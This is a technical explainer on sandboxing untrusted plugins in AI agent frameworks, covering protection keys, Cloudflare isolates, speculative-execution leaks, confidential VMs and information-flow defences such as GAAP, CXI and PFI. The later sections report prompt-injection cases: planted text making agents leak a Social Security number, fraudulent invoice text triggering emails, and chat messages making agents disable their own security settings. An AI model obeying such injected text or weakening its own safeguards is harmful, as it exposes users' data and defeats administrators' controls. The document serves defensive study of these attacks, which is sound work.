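Cloudflare first assigned these keys at random. If a V8 bug makes a script read from another isolate's heap, the read succeeds only if both isolates have the same key. With 12 keys, the chance of a match is 1 in 12, so the processor blocks about 92 percent of these reads. After a blocked read, Cloudflare's system ends the script and alerts the company's engineers.

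The 92 percent figure applies to a stray access to one other isolate. Many isolates must share each key. If a process held 1,200 isolates, about 100 would have any given key. But an attacker can't safely keep trying until they find a match, because the first mismatch ends the script. The chance of reaching two randomly chosen isolates without a fault is 1 in 144.

Corry and Gupta give no figures for how much the keys slow the servers or how often they have stopped a real fault. The deployment shows that the approach is practical at large scale, but it provides less evidence about performance than the academic tests do.

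### Rotating keys between neighbours

Cloudflare removed chance from its protection against one common kind of fault by relying on how V8 arranges each isolate's memory. Most references between objects are 32-bit offsets from a base address instead of full 64-bit addresses. Such an offset can reach only 4 GiB, so even a corrupted one points into the isolate's own region. V8 adds another 4 GiB for buffers and similar data, which makes an 8 GiB region called the V8 sandbox.

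Array accesses can still reach outside this region. V8 finds an element by multiplying its index by the element size and adding the result to the array's starting address. If a memory error has corrupted the array's recorded length, V8 may accept an index that is far too large. With the largest 32-bit index and 8-byte elements, the access can land up to 2³² × 8 bytes, or 32 GiB, beyond the sandbox.

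V8 normally guards against this by leaving 32 GiB of addresses unused on each side of a sandbox, so any access there causes a fault. Cloudflare doesn't have room for these guard regions. On most of today's servers, a Linux process has 128 TiB of addresses, enough for 16,384 sandboxes of 8 GiB placed side by side. With a 32 GiB gap after each one, fewer than 3,300 would fit, even if the process needed no other addresses.

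Cloudflare therefore packs the sandboxes together and assigns their keys in a fixed rotation. The four sandboxes on each side of an isolate cover the full 32 GiB, and none of them has that isolate's key. An out-of-range array access reaches a page with the wrong key and causes a fault, just as it would in an empty guard region. Cloudflare needs real guard regions only at the two ends of each packed area. Five keys would be enough, and with 12, the nearest sandbox with the same key is 88 GiB away.

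Rotating the keys guarantees protection only for accesses within 32 GiB. A fault that produced an arbitrary 64-bit address would still have about a 1 in 12 chance of landing in a distant sandbox with the same key.

Researchers had already used this idea for WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers and V8 can run. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) describes ColorGuard, which gives neighbouring WebAssembly sandboxes different keys so they can serve as each other's guard regions. The paper tests a version that uses memory tagging instead of keys, because no Arm hardware then on sale had the Permission Overlay Extension. Corry and Gupta list Arm among the makers of processors with protection keys, but in early 2026 the approach still required an x86 server.

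Cloudflare also needed V8 to support multiple sandboxes in one process. Previously, all the isolates in a process had to share one sandbox, which limited their combined heaps to 4 GiB. Cloudflare hired the software company Igalia to remove this restriction. Other programs that embed V8 can use Igalia's change, but the modifications that assign the protection keys are internal to Cloudflare.

### The attacker Cloudflare assumes

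Corry and Gupta's threat model excludes attackers who can run their own machine code, but it still assumes a strong attacker, one who has already exploited V8 and can corrupt any data inside their own V8 sandbox. Google makes the same assumption in part of its bug bounty programme, where it pays researchers who can turn such corruption into something more serious.

The assumption that untrusted programs don't include their own native code is more realistic for Cloudflare than for most agent frameworks. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, customers can upload JavaScript and WebAssembly but not native code, so V8 generates the machine instructions that their programs run. A plugin written purely in JavaScript would fit this assumption, but a framework that loaded a plugin with its own native library would need the inspection and system call filters described earlier.

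Cloudflare backs up the assumption with other protections. An attacker who took control of a whole process would have no access to the file system or the network and could communicate only with certain local programs. Cloudflare also groups customers by how much it trusts them, so a program on the free plan never shares a process with one from a large corporate customer. It installs fixes for V8 within a day of their release and has separate measures against leaks through speculative execution.

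### Model-written code in Dynamic Workers

In March 2026, Cloudflare opened the same system to code that AI agents write. Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, announced an open beta of Dynamic Workers, which let a program start a new isolate and supply its code at run time. They recommend that a model write a short program that calls several tools, instead of requesting them one by one. Only the program's final result goes back to the model, so the model has less text to process.

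Such a program deserves as little trust as a stranger's plugin, so the host, the program that starts the isolate, decides what the new code can use. For each tool, the host passes in a stub, an object that stands in for one in the host's isolate. When the code calls a method on the stub, the runtime sends the arguments to the host, runs the real method there and returns the result.

In the mail assistant, the permission table, the mail password and the code that performs the check would stay in the host's isolate. The model-written program would receive only a stub with one method for sending mail. When the program called it, the host would look up the send-mail row in the table, compare the recipient with the company's addresses and, if it matched one, log in and send the message.

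The host can also attach settings to a stub, such as a user's name or an access key. Cloudflare's *Bindings* gives the example of an agent that can post to one chat room. The room's name and the access key are in the stub's settings, so the agent's code can't see them or choose another room. Code can't forge a stub, and can get one only if another part of the program passes it one.

With the call gate, the "edit this row" function could not determine whether a request came from the administrator's settings page or the PDF plugin. Stubs solve this because the host can give the editing method to the settings page and withhold it from the plugin, so holding the stub proves that the caller is authorized.

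A new isolate inherits the host's network access by default, which usually means the whole internet, so the host has to turn this off explicitly. According to Cloudflare's *egress control*, the safest way to design a sandbox is to block the internet first and then provide specific capabilities through stubs. If the model's code needs to make web requests, the host can intercept each one and add the credentials itself.

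Zite, a company that builds applications from users' chat messages, runs millions of requests a day on Dynamic Workers. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in the software that runs virtual machines, so they list protection keys as one of several extra layers of defense. The keys help only when V8 has failed, and only because each isolate has its own heap.

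### Changes for an agent framework

EmDash, a website content management system that Cloudflare introduced in April 2026, shows what a plugin framework gains and loses by adopting isolates. It has the same problem with third-party plugins as an AI agent does, and it can run many of them either in its main process or in a Dynamic Worker. Each plugin declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading content, but EmDash's *Plugin Sandbox* calls these declarations "documentation, not enforcement" when the plugin runs in the main process.

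| | Plugin in the main process | Plugin in its own isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Declared capabilities | Advisory | Enforced at each call |
| Site database | Full access | Only through the host's methods |
| Network | Unrestricted | Only to approved addresses, through the host |
| Environment variables, which often hold passwords | Readable | Not available |
| Processor time | Unlimited | 50 milliseconds per call by default |

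EmDash plugins can run in either mode because they use EmDash through a set of methods, which the host can replace with stubs. To copy this arrangement, a framework that gives plugins its live session object would first have to replace that object with methods and copied data. It would then keep the permission table and the policy check in the host's isolate, and run every tool that needs a permission from there.

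Some plugins would lose features if isolated. EmDash's isolated plugins can't add web endpoints or custom administration pages built with React, an interface library. They also can't use the built-in Node.js modules for files or for starting other programs, according to EmDash's *Capabilities and security*. The default limit on processor time could be too low for converting a long PDF.

The operator also needs a suitable runtime for the isolates. Without one, EmDash skips the isolated plugins at startup. The operator can move them into the main process, but then they have the same access as the rest of the site. In May 2026, EmDash's *Choosing a plugin format* described support for isolated plugins on Node.js as still in development. That support would use workerd, the open-source version of Cloudflare's runtime. However, *How workerd, the Cloudflare Workers runtime, is built* explains that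 people who run workerd themselves have to provide the surrounding isolation, resource limits and updates.

They would also have to modify V8 so that each isolate's heap has its own protection key and the thread changes its key register whenever it moves between isolates. The limited number of keys would be less of a problem for an agent framework than it is for Cloudflare. A host with ten plugins needs 11 isolates, so each could have a different key, and a stray access to another isolate's heap would always cause a fault.

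This arrangement does not cover native libraries. The PDF converter's C code could run in an isolate if its author compiled it to WebAssembly, which V8 confines just as it does JavaScript. Otherwise, the framework would have to run it in a separate process or behind a boundary like BinWrap's. Cloudflare's isolates can also run Python, though Varda and colleagues note that JavaScript loads and runs much faster for the short programs that agents write. A Python plugin would also need WebAssembly versions of any native libraries it depends on.

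## What the boundary assumes about the processor, kernel and host

The defences described so far, from ERIM's call gate to Cloudflare's isolates, deal with code inside the process, but they all depend on layers beneath it that can override a protection key. One such layer is the hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one physical computer.

| Layer | What the permission table needs from it | What can happen otherwise |
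|---|---|---|
| Processor | It applies the key register's rule to every data access and leaves no trace of reads it cancels | Plugin code may infer protected data |
| Kernel | It keeps the right key on the table's page and gives each thread its own register value | Whoever controls the kernel can read and change the table |
| Hypervisor | It leaves the virtual machine's memory alone | Whoever controls the host can read and change the table |
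| Machine's owner | They run the genuine framework on an unmodified kernel | The rules may never have been in force |

### Leaks through speculative execution

In speculative execution, a processor saves time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and starting on them before it knows whether the prediction was right. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, and the program's registers and memory look as if those instructions had never run. Intel's *Hardware Features and Behavior Related to Speculative Execution* (2026) explains that the discarded instructions can still leave traces, for example in which data the processor's cache holds. Code that measures how long later memory accesses take can sometimes use these traces to infer data that it isn't allowed to read. Spectre is a well-known family of such leaks.

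Whether a protection key blocks a speculative read depends on the processor. In 2018, Park and colleagues reported that Intel's processors checked a page's key only after loading the data into the cache, so a forbidden read could reveal the page's contents. Later processors fix this in hardware. According to earlier guidance from Intel, a forbidden read on processors with the fix returns no data, even speculatively, and leaves the cache unchanged. On processors with keys but without the fix, the read may still return data speculatively if the data was already in the innermost cache.

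Even a processor with the fix blocks only the reads that the key register currently forbids. The register allows access to the table while the policy check runs, so the key doesn't limit the trusted code's speculative reads. Intel's document describes separate protections for such code, including a barrier instruction that holds back later instructions until earlier ones have finished.

In August 2026, *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by Schwarzl and Pedersen, reported a leak between two customer programs on Cloudflare's production servers. Using programs they controlled, they read up to 12 bits a second with 99 percent accuracy. They did this research in 2024 and early 2025, before Cloudflare put protection keys on its isolates' heaps, and they give no leakage rate for servers with keys. Cloudflare has since blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone had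 used it. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that keys reduce what can leak but are "not a complete answer" to Spectre.

### What a leak means for tokens and for rules

Twelve bits a second is slow for copying documents but fast enough to read a short secret. At that rate, a 128-bit approval token would take about 11 seconds to read, and a full 4 KiB page about 45 minutes. A plugin that learned the token could get a call approved without changing the permission table.

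Rules that must be protected from changes but don't need to be secret are much safer. Intel notes that these leaks don't let an attacker modify or delete data, so the send-mail row would still block outside addresses.

A framework can therefore reduce the damage by keeping fewer secrets in the process. If the policy check looks up the user's consent in the protected table, a plugin gains nothing by reading that entry. The same applies to an administrator's signature on a rule change, because the framework needs only the public key to verify it, and the private key can stay on the administrator's machine.

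The mail password is harder to protect because the assistant has to use it. Intel says that attacks from within the same process that exploit one kind of speculative execution are most likely in managed runtimes, such as those that run scripts. It lists separate processes among the defences, which is a reason to keep the password in another process even if the rules stay behind a protection key.

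### The kernel

The kernel assigns keys and saves the key register. It can also reach the same physical memory through its own addresses, where the process's keys have no effect. Protection keys therefore do not protect against the kernel or an attacker who controls it.

Such an attacker might start in the PDF library and exploit a kernel bug through a system call. *More Granular, Less Trust* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Linux has about 26 million lines of code, although any one machine runs only part of it. Filtering the library's system calls makes this attack harder because the library can then reach less kernel code.

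Arm plans a second version of its Permission Overlay Extension that could help with the filtering, because it can forbid code on particular pages from making any system calls (Weidmann 2025, *Future Architecture Technologies*). But the kernel fills in the tables that hold these rules, so Sartakov assumes a trustworthy kernel in the programming model for this version.

Separate processes depend on the kernel in the same way as keys do, so distrust of the kernel is a reason to consider designs that move the boundary below it, rather than to choose processes over keys. Liu and colleagues' CCAegis does this with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which includes a table of who may access each page of physical memory. Only the firmware, a layer of software more privileged than the kernel, can change this table, and the processor checks it in addition to the kernel's page tables.

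CCAegis uses several such tables and switches between them as a program runs:

1. A developer marks a secret in the program's source code, such as an encryption key.
2. The compiler works out which functions handle the secret or data derived from it, and inserts a request to the firmware at the start and end of each one.
3. When a thread enters one of these functions, the firmware switches to a table that makes the secret's memory accessible.
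4. When the thread leaves, the firmware switches back to a table that closes that memory. The kernel's own table never allows access to it.

The protected versions of five applications, including NGINX, took 1.01 to 1.43 times as long to run as the originals. The protected functions made up 10.57 to 35.26 percent of the code. The firmware has about 590,000 lines of code, far fewer than Linux. However, each switch requires a call to the firmware, whereas switching with a protection key requires only a register write.

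Protecting the permission table in this way would not be enough for the mail assistant. A hostile kernel could leave the table intact and change the framework's code to skip the policy check. The protected part would also have to contain the mail password and the code that uses it, or the kernel could use the password to log in to the mail server.

### The hypervisor and the machine's owner

If the assistant runs on a rented cloud server, the hypervisor belongs to the cloud provider. On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can read and change all the memory, whatever keys the guest's kernel has assigned. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, makes the same point about software defences such as prompt filters and tool sandboxes, which someone with enough privilege at a lower layer of the system can bypass without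 anyone noticing.

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor prevents the hypervisor from reading the machine's memory, and the hardware can produce a signed statement of which software the machine started with. Checking that statement from another machine is called remote attestation. A company could withhold its mail password from the assistant until the statement matched the software it expected. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

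The boundary surrounds the whole virtual machine, including its kernel, the framework and every plugin, so it doesn't stop the PDF library from changing the send-mail row. Protection keys are meant to prevent that. A company that distrusts both its plugins and its cloud provider would want a keyed permission table inside a confidential virtual machine. Forough and colleagues also warn that protecting one component doesn't protect the services it communicates with, and they found no established framework that covers a complete agent.

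On a personal computer, the owner has the same power as a cloud provider. Someone with administrator rights can replace the kernel, inspect the process with a debugger, or edit the permission file before the framework loads it. This is harmless when the rules exist to protect the owner. But in the mail example, the company's administrator wrote the send-mail rule. If the assistant runs on a laptop that an employee controls, protection keys can't make the employee follow that rule.

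### AgenTEE

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, April 2026) is a system for agents that run on a user's own device. It assumes that the companies supplying the agent, the model and the third-party applications don't trust one another or the device's operating system, so it runs each component in its own confidential virtual machine on Arm CCA.

When a component starts, its supplier uses an attestation to check that the machine is running the expected software. The supplier sends the valuable part, such as the model's weights or the agent's code, only after this check succeeds. The components exchange messages through shared memory that the device's main operating system can't read. The operating system still handles scheduling and the user interface, and passes the user's requests to the agent.

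Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a trip planner with two small language models. They compared AgenTEE with two weaker arrangements, one using separate processes and the other ordinary virtual machines. The table shows the median time in seconds for one request to the model.

| Agent and model | Separate processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 | 96.29 | 98.25 |
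| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 | 284.90 | 289.55 |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 | 168.99 | 170.77 |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 | 473.26 | 485.18 |

AgenTEE was less than 5.15 percent slower than separate processes and less than 2.53 percent slower than ordinary virtual machines. These percentages are hard to apply to tool calls because the tests timed only exchanges between the agent and the model. The model took minutes to answer on the small development board, so even a slow boundary would have added only a small percentage. The board ran a prototype of CCA because no hardware supporting CCA was on sale yet.

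For the mail assistant, AgenTEE's main advantage is that the PDF converter would run in its own virtual machine and could not reach the permission table, even with full control of its own kernel. If the framework loaded the converter as a plugin inside the agent's virtual machine, the two would share memory again. The design also relies on the device's main operating system to deliver the user's requests unaltered, and it does not cover physical attacks or Spectre-style leaks.

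### Attesting an Arm application from inside

Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity already provide a form of attestation on phones. They let a company's server check that a genuine copy of its app has started on an unmodified system, but they can't show what happens to the app afterwards. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, October 2026) describes ARA, a system for extending this trust into the running process with Arm's protection keys.

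1. The phone's attestation service vouches for the app and the operating system. The app includes a small loader.
2. The loader runs before anything else and compares ARA's trusted library with a known fingerprint.
3. The trusted library checks the rest of the app in the same way and removes any instruction that writes to the key register. It then installs a system call filter and assigns the keys.
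4. The app's ordinary code starts. It can't read, write or execute the trusted library's pages, and it can enter the library only through a short piece of code with its own key.

The phone's attestation covers the code that sets up the keys. A server that accepts the attestation therefore also has evidence that the keys are in place, and it can send a secret that only the trusted library can decrypt. A company could use this to withhold the mail password from any phone with an altered assistant or operating system.

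Scanning for forbidden instructions is simpler on Arm than on x86. Arm instructions all have the same length and start at regular addresses, so a forbidden instruction can't appear by chance inside another one.

Joia Neto and colleagues compared ARA with moving the trusted code to a separate process. When the trusted code decrypted a 2 GB video, ARA added 0.13 seconds and separate processes added 8 to 12 times as much. A second test recorded the jumps that programs made as they ran, which requires very frequent calls. ARA was about 30 to 55 times faster in that test, and a Python interpreter finished in 1.1 seconds instead of 55.5. An agent calls its policy check far less often, so ARA would save much less time.

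These speeds are estimates because no commercial device has the Arm feature. On a real Arm chip, the researchers replaced each write to the key register with a write to a different register, which takes time but enforces nothing. They ran the version with working keys in an emulator. The prototype handles only one thread. ARA also still trusts the kernel after the phone has attested it, so a later attack on the kernel would defeat ARA.

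### Which machines have protection keys

In practice, protection keys are available on recent x86 machines running Linux.

| Machine | Availability |
|---|---|
| Intel servers | Since Skylake |
| Intel desktops and laptops | Since Tiger Lake |
| AMD servers and desktops | Since Zen 3 |
| x86 cloud virtual machines | Only if the hypervisor makes the feature visible |
| Arm servers | In the specification and in Linux, but not in commercial hardware |
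| Macs with Apple processors | None |

The word `ospke` appears in `/proc/cpuinfo` only if the processor has memory protection keys and the kernel has turned them on. Tang used this to check a machine with an AMD processor.

That check is especially useful in the cloud, because the hypervisor controls which processor features are visible to a virtual machine, so two virtual machines on the same model of chip can differ. A provider that moves customers' virtual machines between servers has a reason to hide any feature that only some of the servers have. There doesn't seem to be a published list of which cloud machines offer protection keys, so an operator has to test each machine type.

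Arm servers have software support for protection keys, but their processors lack the feature. Joia Neto and colleagues stated in October 2026 that no commercial Arm device has it, which includes current Macs because they use Apple's Arm-based chips. macOS also doesn't provide the Linux `pkey` calls. Running Linux in a virtual machine on a Mac wouldn't help, because the kernel would find no hardware support and `pkey_alloc` would fail. Many people run personal agents such as OpenClaw on Macs, so a defence based on protection keys wouldn't protect a large share of the agents that load strangers' plugins.

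### When the keys are missing

An agent framework designed around protection keys will eventually run on a machine that doesn't support them. The easiest response is to ignore the error from `pkey_alloc` and put the permission table on an ordinary page. The policy check would still refuse mail to outside addresses, and every test of the assistant's normal behaviour would pass, because a protection key has no visible effect until code attempts an access it forbids. The operator would learn that the key was missing only if a plugin changed the table and someone noticed the result.

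An operator who wrongly believes that protection keys are active may take risks because of it, such as installing a PDF converter from an unknown developer. When keys are unavailable, a framework should therefore either refuse to start or show a clear warning that its permission table is unprotected. Refusing to start suits a company whose rules depend on the boundary. A warning may be enough for someone who runs only plugins they wrote themselves, as long as it appears where they will see it and not just in a log file.

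A compromise is to start without the risky plugins, as EmDash does when it has no runtime for its isolated plugins. The mail assistant could keep its own mail tools and leave out the PDF converter until the operator moved it to a machine that supports protection keys or explicitly accepted the risk.

Checking for `ospke` shows that the feature exists but not that the framework has set it up correctly. The framework could test its setup by starting a short-lived child process that tries to write to a page with the same key and access rule as the permission table. A successful write would show, before the framework loaded any plugin, that the table was unprotected.

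## Authority that lies outside the protected memory

Even if this self-test passes and only the trusted component can write to the mail assistant's permission table, the assistant can still break its administrator's rules. The table has an effect only if the policy check consults it, receives a true description of the request, and controls what happens next. A protection key on the table's page guarantees none of these conditions, as five events involving the PDF converter show.

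| Event | Does the key help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| The converter opens files or network connections without asking the policy check | Not by itself, but the key register can show the kernel which component is calling | File and network rights for each component |
| The policy file changes on disk and the framework reloads it | No | A file that the plugin can't write, or a signed one |
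| The recipient changes between the check and the sending of the email | Partly, by protecting the checked copy | An approval that covers only the exact request |
| The converter's text leads the model to request a harmful but permitted email | No | Tracking where data came from, and separate model contexts |
| The converter gives the policy check false information | No | Information from a source the plugin doesn't control |

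### File and network rights

The kernel grants file and network access to a whole process. The converter can therefore open the user's documents or connect to an outside server with the same rights as the mail tools, without running the policy check. Memory protection keys don't prevent this, because the converter doesn't touch the protected pages.

Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues describe an extension to ERIM that uses the register to determine which component is calling. During startup, ERIM configures the kernel to restrict certain resources, such as part of the file system or some system calls. The kernel then refuses any request for them unless the register holds the value that opens the protected pages. Untrusted code can't keep that value, so it has to request these resources from the trusted component through the call gate.

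ERIM already controls requests for executable memory in this way. Its second process would slow down a program that opens many files, but according to the paper, an eight-line kernel change would let Linux's own system call filter read the key register instead.

In the mail assistant, the kernel could refuse all network connections from untrusted code. The converter doesn't need network access, but the mail tools do, and the earlier mapping treats them as untrusted too, so the code that connects to the mail server would have to move behind the gate. This extension also can't distinguish a Python plugin from the rest of a Python framework, because both run with the interpreter's register value. A sandbox around the converter alone would avoid both problems.

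Existing agents have few such limits. Pirch and colleagues tested whether someone chatting with an agent could make it message a third person. All four agents did so, although their designers had built them to reply only to the people who contact them. A plugin with access to the same messaging account could send such messages without having to persuade the model.

### Policy files

A permission table usually starts as a file. If the converter changes that file and the framework reloads it, the trusted component itself copies the altered rules into protected memory, and the key then protects those altered rules.

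By default, OpenClaw applies ordinary configuration changes while it is running. When a plugin's settings change, it also replaces the running plugin and registers it again with the new values. OpenClaw's built-in configuration tool can read settings but not write them, so the model must request changes through a separate route that checks the session's permissions. These limits don't apply to plugin code that can write to the configuration file directly.

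In Pirch and colleagues' tests, a chat message could make IronClaw and an April 2026 version of OpenClaw edit their own configuration to disable security measures. The attack didn't work on Nanobot or on NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a container and prevents it from changing its configuration files.

The simplest protection is to store the policy file under a different user account, so that the framework can read it but not change it. Alternatively, the administrator can sign the file, and the trusted component can verify the signature before loading it. The trusted component must also reject older signed versions, which might contain rules the administrator has since tightened. If the framework never reloads its policy while plugins are running, a tampered file has no effect until the next restart.

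### Changes between check and use

Even if the policy check examines a protected copy of the request, the mail tool may read the recipient from ordinary memory, where the converter can change it after the check.

OpenClaw deals with a similar problem when a user approves a command for a paired computer. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the approval covers the exact arguments, the working directory, the program's path and any environment variables the request sets. OpenClaw saves a plan of the command, runs that plan after approval, and rejects any edits to the command, directory or session made after it asked the user.

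An unchanged command can still do something different if the script it runs has changed. OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to the script file too, and refuses to run the command if the file has changed since approval. OpenClaw describes this check as best-effort. When a plugin requests approval for a tool call and proposes new parameters, OpenClaw saves both the original and the proposed parameters. A missing, mismatched or late answer blocks the call.

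These approvals prevent a later request from replacing the one the user saw, but they don't protect the saved plan from code in the same process. A key could do that if the trusted component kept the approved message in protected memory and sent it from there.

### Misleading text and false information

Suppose the converter returns a sentence that isn't in the invoice, saying that the supplier has new bank details and that the accounts department should be told. The model requests an email to that department. The policy check approves the email because the recipient has a company address, and the company may then pay the wrong person.

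This can happen even if the converter isn't malicious, because whoever sent the invoice could have written the sentence. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the basic failure between agents and tools as treating a tool's output as a trusted instruction. A stricter permission table would help little, since employees often need to email the accounts department. The table would need a rule about where the message's content came from.

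False information can also cause errors in the policy check itself. Suppose another rule forbids sending confidential attachments, and the check uses the converter to read each attachment. If the converter returns a blank page for a confidential file, the check approves the file. The check should instead rely on something the converter doesn't control, such as a confidentiality label in the company's document store.

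If a plugin must contribute to the decision, the framework can let it refuse calls but not authorise them. OpenClaw's *Building plugins* gives an example of a hook that can block a tool call but can't override OpenClaw's other restrictions. A faulty hook might fail to block a call it should have blocked, but it can't allow one that the other rules forbid.

Using a language model as the safety check doesn't remove this weakness. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, tested a judge model that receives everything the agent receives, including untrusted text. In one test, they planted an instruction telling the agent to replace the user's phone number with their Social Security number. The substitution was possible in only two of the 20 tasks, and the judge approved the disclosure in both.

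They also tested Conseca, a system in which a separate model sets the rules using only trusted information. It approved both disclosures too, because it had no information showing that the number wasn't a phone number. Unlike Conseca, the judge could be misled by what it read. In both cases, a record of where the number came from would have shown whether it was a phone number.

### Tracking where private data goes

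Stanley and colleagues' own system, GAAP, keeps such a record. It labels private data and checks the labels whenever a tool call would send data to an outside party.

1. The model writes a short program for the task. The program refers to private values by name, such as "date of birth", and the model doesn't see the values.
2. GAAP analyses the program to work out which private data could reach each tool call. A value from the user's private store has its name as a label, and the result of a tool call has a label that identifies the call, such as the path of the file it read.
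3. Before each call, GAAP looks in a permission database for a rule on whether this recipient may have this data. If there is no rule, it asks the user and can save the answer.
4. GAAP records each disclosure in a log. If an airline's website later returns a passport number that the user once gave it, the reply gets the passport number's label again.

The experiment covered 20 tasks and three kinds of planted instruction, with GPT-5 as the model. The table also shows how many ordinary tasks each system completed, including those in AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, banking, messaging and travel.

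| System | Disclosed the Social Security number in every tool call | Disclosed it as a phone number | Completed the 20 tasks | Completed AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75% | 100% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Judge model | 15% | 100% | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| Conseca | 0% | 100% | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| GAAP | 0% | 0% | 76.0% | 64.6% |

GAAP also blocked every attempt in the third test to add the user's phone number to emails. Tasks took 13 percent longer on average than without protection. Over the 20 tasks, GAAP requested 55 permissions in 39 prompts, though it would need fewer as its database filled up. The larger drop on AgentDojo suggests that the loss of usefulness depends heavily on the kind of work.

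In the mail assistant, the converter's text would have the PDF's label, so GAAP would check whether the PDF's contents may go to the chosen recipient. This would stop the assistant from sending a salary letter to the wrong colleague, unless the user allowed it. It wouldn't stop the assistant from sending the false bank details to accounts if the user had already allowed invoices to go there, because GAAP protects confidentiality and doesn't check whether data is correct.

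### Checking the authority behind each part of a call

The false bank details raise a different question, which is whether the invoice's text should have been able to trigger an email at all. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, presents a system, CXI, that checks what influenced each part of a tool call. Its labels distinguish four kinds of data:

- Trusted data includes the user's request, the policy and recorded approvals.
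- Writable context is anything an attacker could have written or influenced, such as an email or a tool's output.
- A typed release is a value from writable context that trusted code has validated for one particular field.
- Opaque data is text that the agent may copy but that can't authorise anything.

CXI enforces its rules immediately before an action. It puts the proposed call into a standard form, called an action manifest, and checks three things. Each protected field, such as the tool or the recipient, needs a trusted source or a typed release for that field. If the tool will interpret the content, as with a shell command or a code change, the exact effect needs authorisation. The call also needs a permit, which CXI uses up when it approves the action.

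In CXI, all three authorisations refer to a digest of the manifest, a short value computed from its contents. If anything changes between the check and the action, the digest no longer matches and the action fails.

The invoice's text couldn't choose the recipient or make the mail assistant send an email, so the assistant wouldn't send the message to accounts if the user had asked only for a summary. But if the user had asked it to forward the invoice's details to accounts, the message could still include the false bank details as opaque data. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such text can influence the people who read it.

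CXI completed 231 of 400 coding tasks safely, and no unauthorised action got through. Of the other 169 tasks, 73 failed because CXI couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because the proposed change lacked authorisation. The remaining 35 ran but didn't achieve the goal. In a separate set of 720 AgentDojo runs across six configurations, CXI authorised 204 actions and again found no violations among them.

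The absence of violations is meaningful because the models did propose forbidden actions. In one adversarial test, 196 of 300 proposals used a value without authority. A simpler check of only the call's format let unauthorised actions through in all 192 test cases, while CXI let none through.

These results depend on the policy being correct. An audit of the rules for 24 kinds of action recorded 18 problems, including nine of high severity. Some rules, for example, didn't limit which fields a validated value could fill. The final audit found nothing that would block using the tested policies, but Santos-Grueiro notes that policies written by other people would still need review.

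### Separating what the model reads

Pirch and colleagues argue that agents need to separate the model's context, the text it reads before choosing an action, much as an operating system separates programs' memory. Programs run in sequence each have their own memory and pass on only their output, but an agent usually puts the results of all its tools into one context. Text from a PDF converter can therefore influence how the model uses a mail tool.

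None of the four agents tested isolates one tool's results from another's. With each agent, one user could also obtain information that another user had given it in confidence. OpenClaw failed all 16 tests, and IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, failed seven. An agent failed a test if the attack worked in any of three attempts.

These numbers depend on the model. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. With GPT-5.5, five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded, though the researchers didn't adapt their prompts to that model. A model that refuses more requests makes an agent safer, but its refusals don't stop plugin code that acts without the model.

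Pirch and colleagues conclude that isolating tool execution isn't enough. They suggest giving each tool call a fresh context that contains only the data it needs, with explicit channels for input and output.

Kim, Choi and Lee had already built a similar system, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), described in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025). PFI labels each tool result as trusted or untrusted according to its source, with untrusted as the default. It then divides the work between a trusted agent, which has all the user's permissions but doesn't see untrusted text, and an untrusted agent, which reads that text but has few permissions or none.

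In the mail assistant, PFI would store the converter's text in a table and give the trusted agent only a reference, such as #DATA0. The trusted agent would ask the untrusted agent to extract the amount due, and would receive another reference. If the trusted agent put a reference into an email, PFI would show the user the text and its source and ask for approval. PFI also asks the user before letting the trusted agent follow untrusted text as an instruction.

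Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models on AgentDojo and on a set of operating-system tasks. No attack succeeded, while attacks on an unprotected agent affected 39 to 81 percent of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model. The share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed without falling to an attack rose on average from 27.84 to 55.67 percent. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if PFI warned the user, so the result depends on users reading the warnings and refusing.

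PFI showed an average of 1.49 warnings per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks about every tool call. It took 63 percent longer and used 91 percent more tokens, the units of text that models process. PFI failed 108 tasks that the unprotected agent completed, about 55 percent of them because the model used a reference incorrectly. The tests used models from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

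Separating context is harder than separating memory. A key can give a plugin read-only access to a page, but any text a model reads can influence anything it writes next. PFI therefore keeps all untrusted text out of the trusted agent's context.

Because the internal calculations of open-weight models are accessible, CXI can make these models give no weight to untrusted text elsewhere in the context while they fill in a protected field. The basic version still lets that text influence the field indirectly through words the model has already generated, so stricter versions exclude those words too. Models available only through an online service don't expose these controls, so CXI has to limit the text it sends for each field instead.

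### Protecting the labels

Systems that track data cover events that a protection key can't, but they also depend on memory protection. Without it, a plugin in the same process might be able to change their labels, references and permits.

If the PDF library relabeled its own untrusted output as trusted, PFI would show that text to the trusted agent without a warning. If it removed a row from GAAP's disclosure log, a later reply could lose its label. If it marked a used CXI permit as unused, the assistant might send the same email twice. Kim and colleagues assume that tools work correctly, and Santos-Grueiro assumes trusted tools and a trusted runtime. Neither assumption covers a compromised native plugin inside the framework.

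A framework could store the labels with the permission table, behind a call gate. The trusted component would then have to assign each label itself, based on which plugin it had called. PFI lets tool developers declare their own tools' results trustworthy, which is reasonable for a company's own database but not for a converter written by a stranger.
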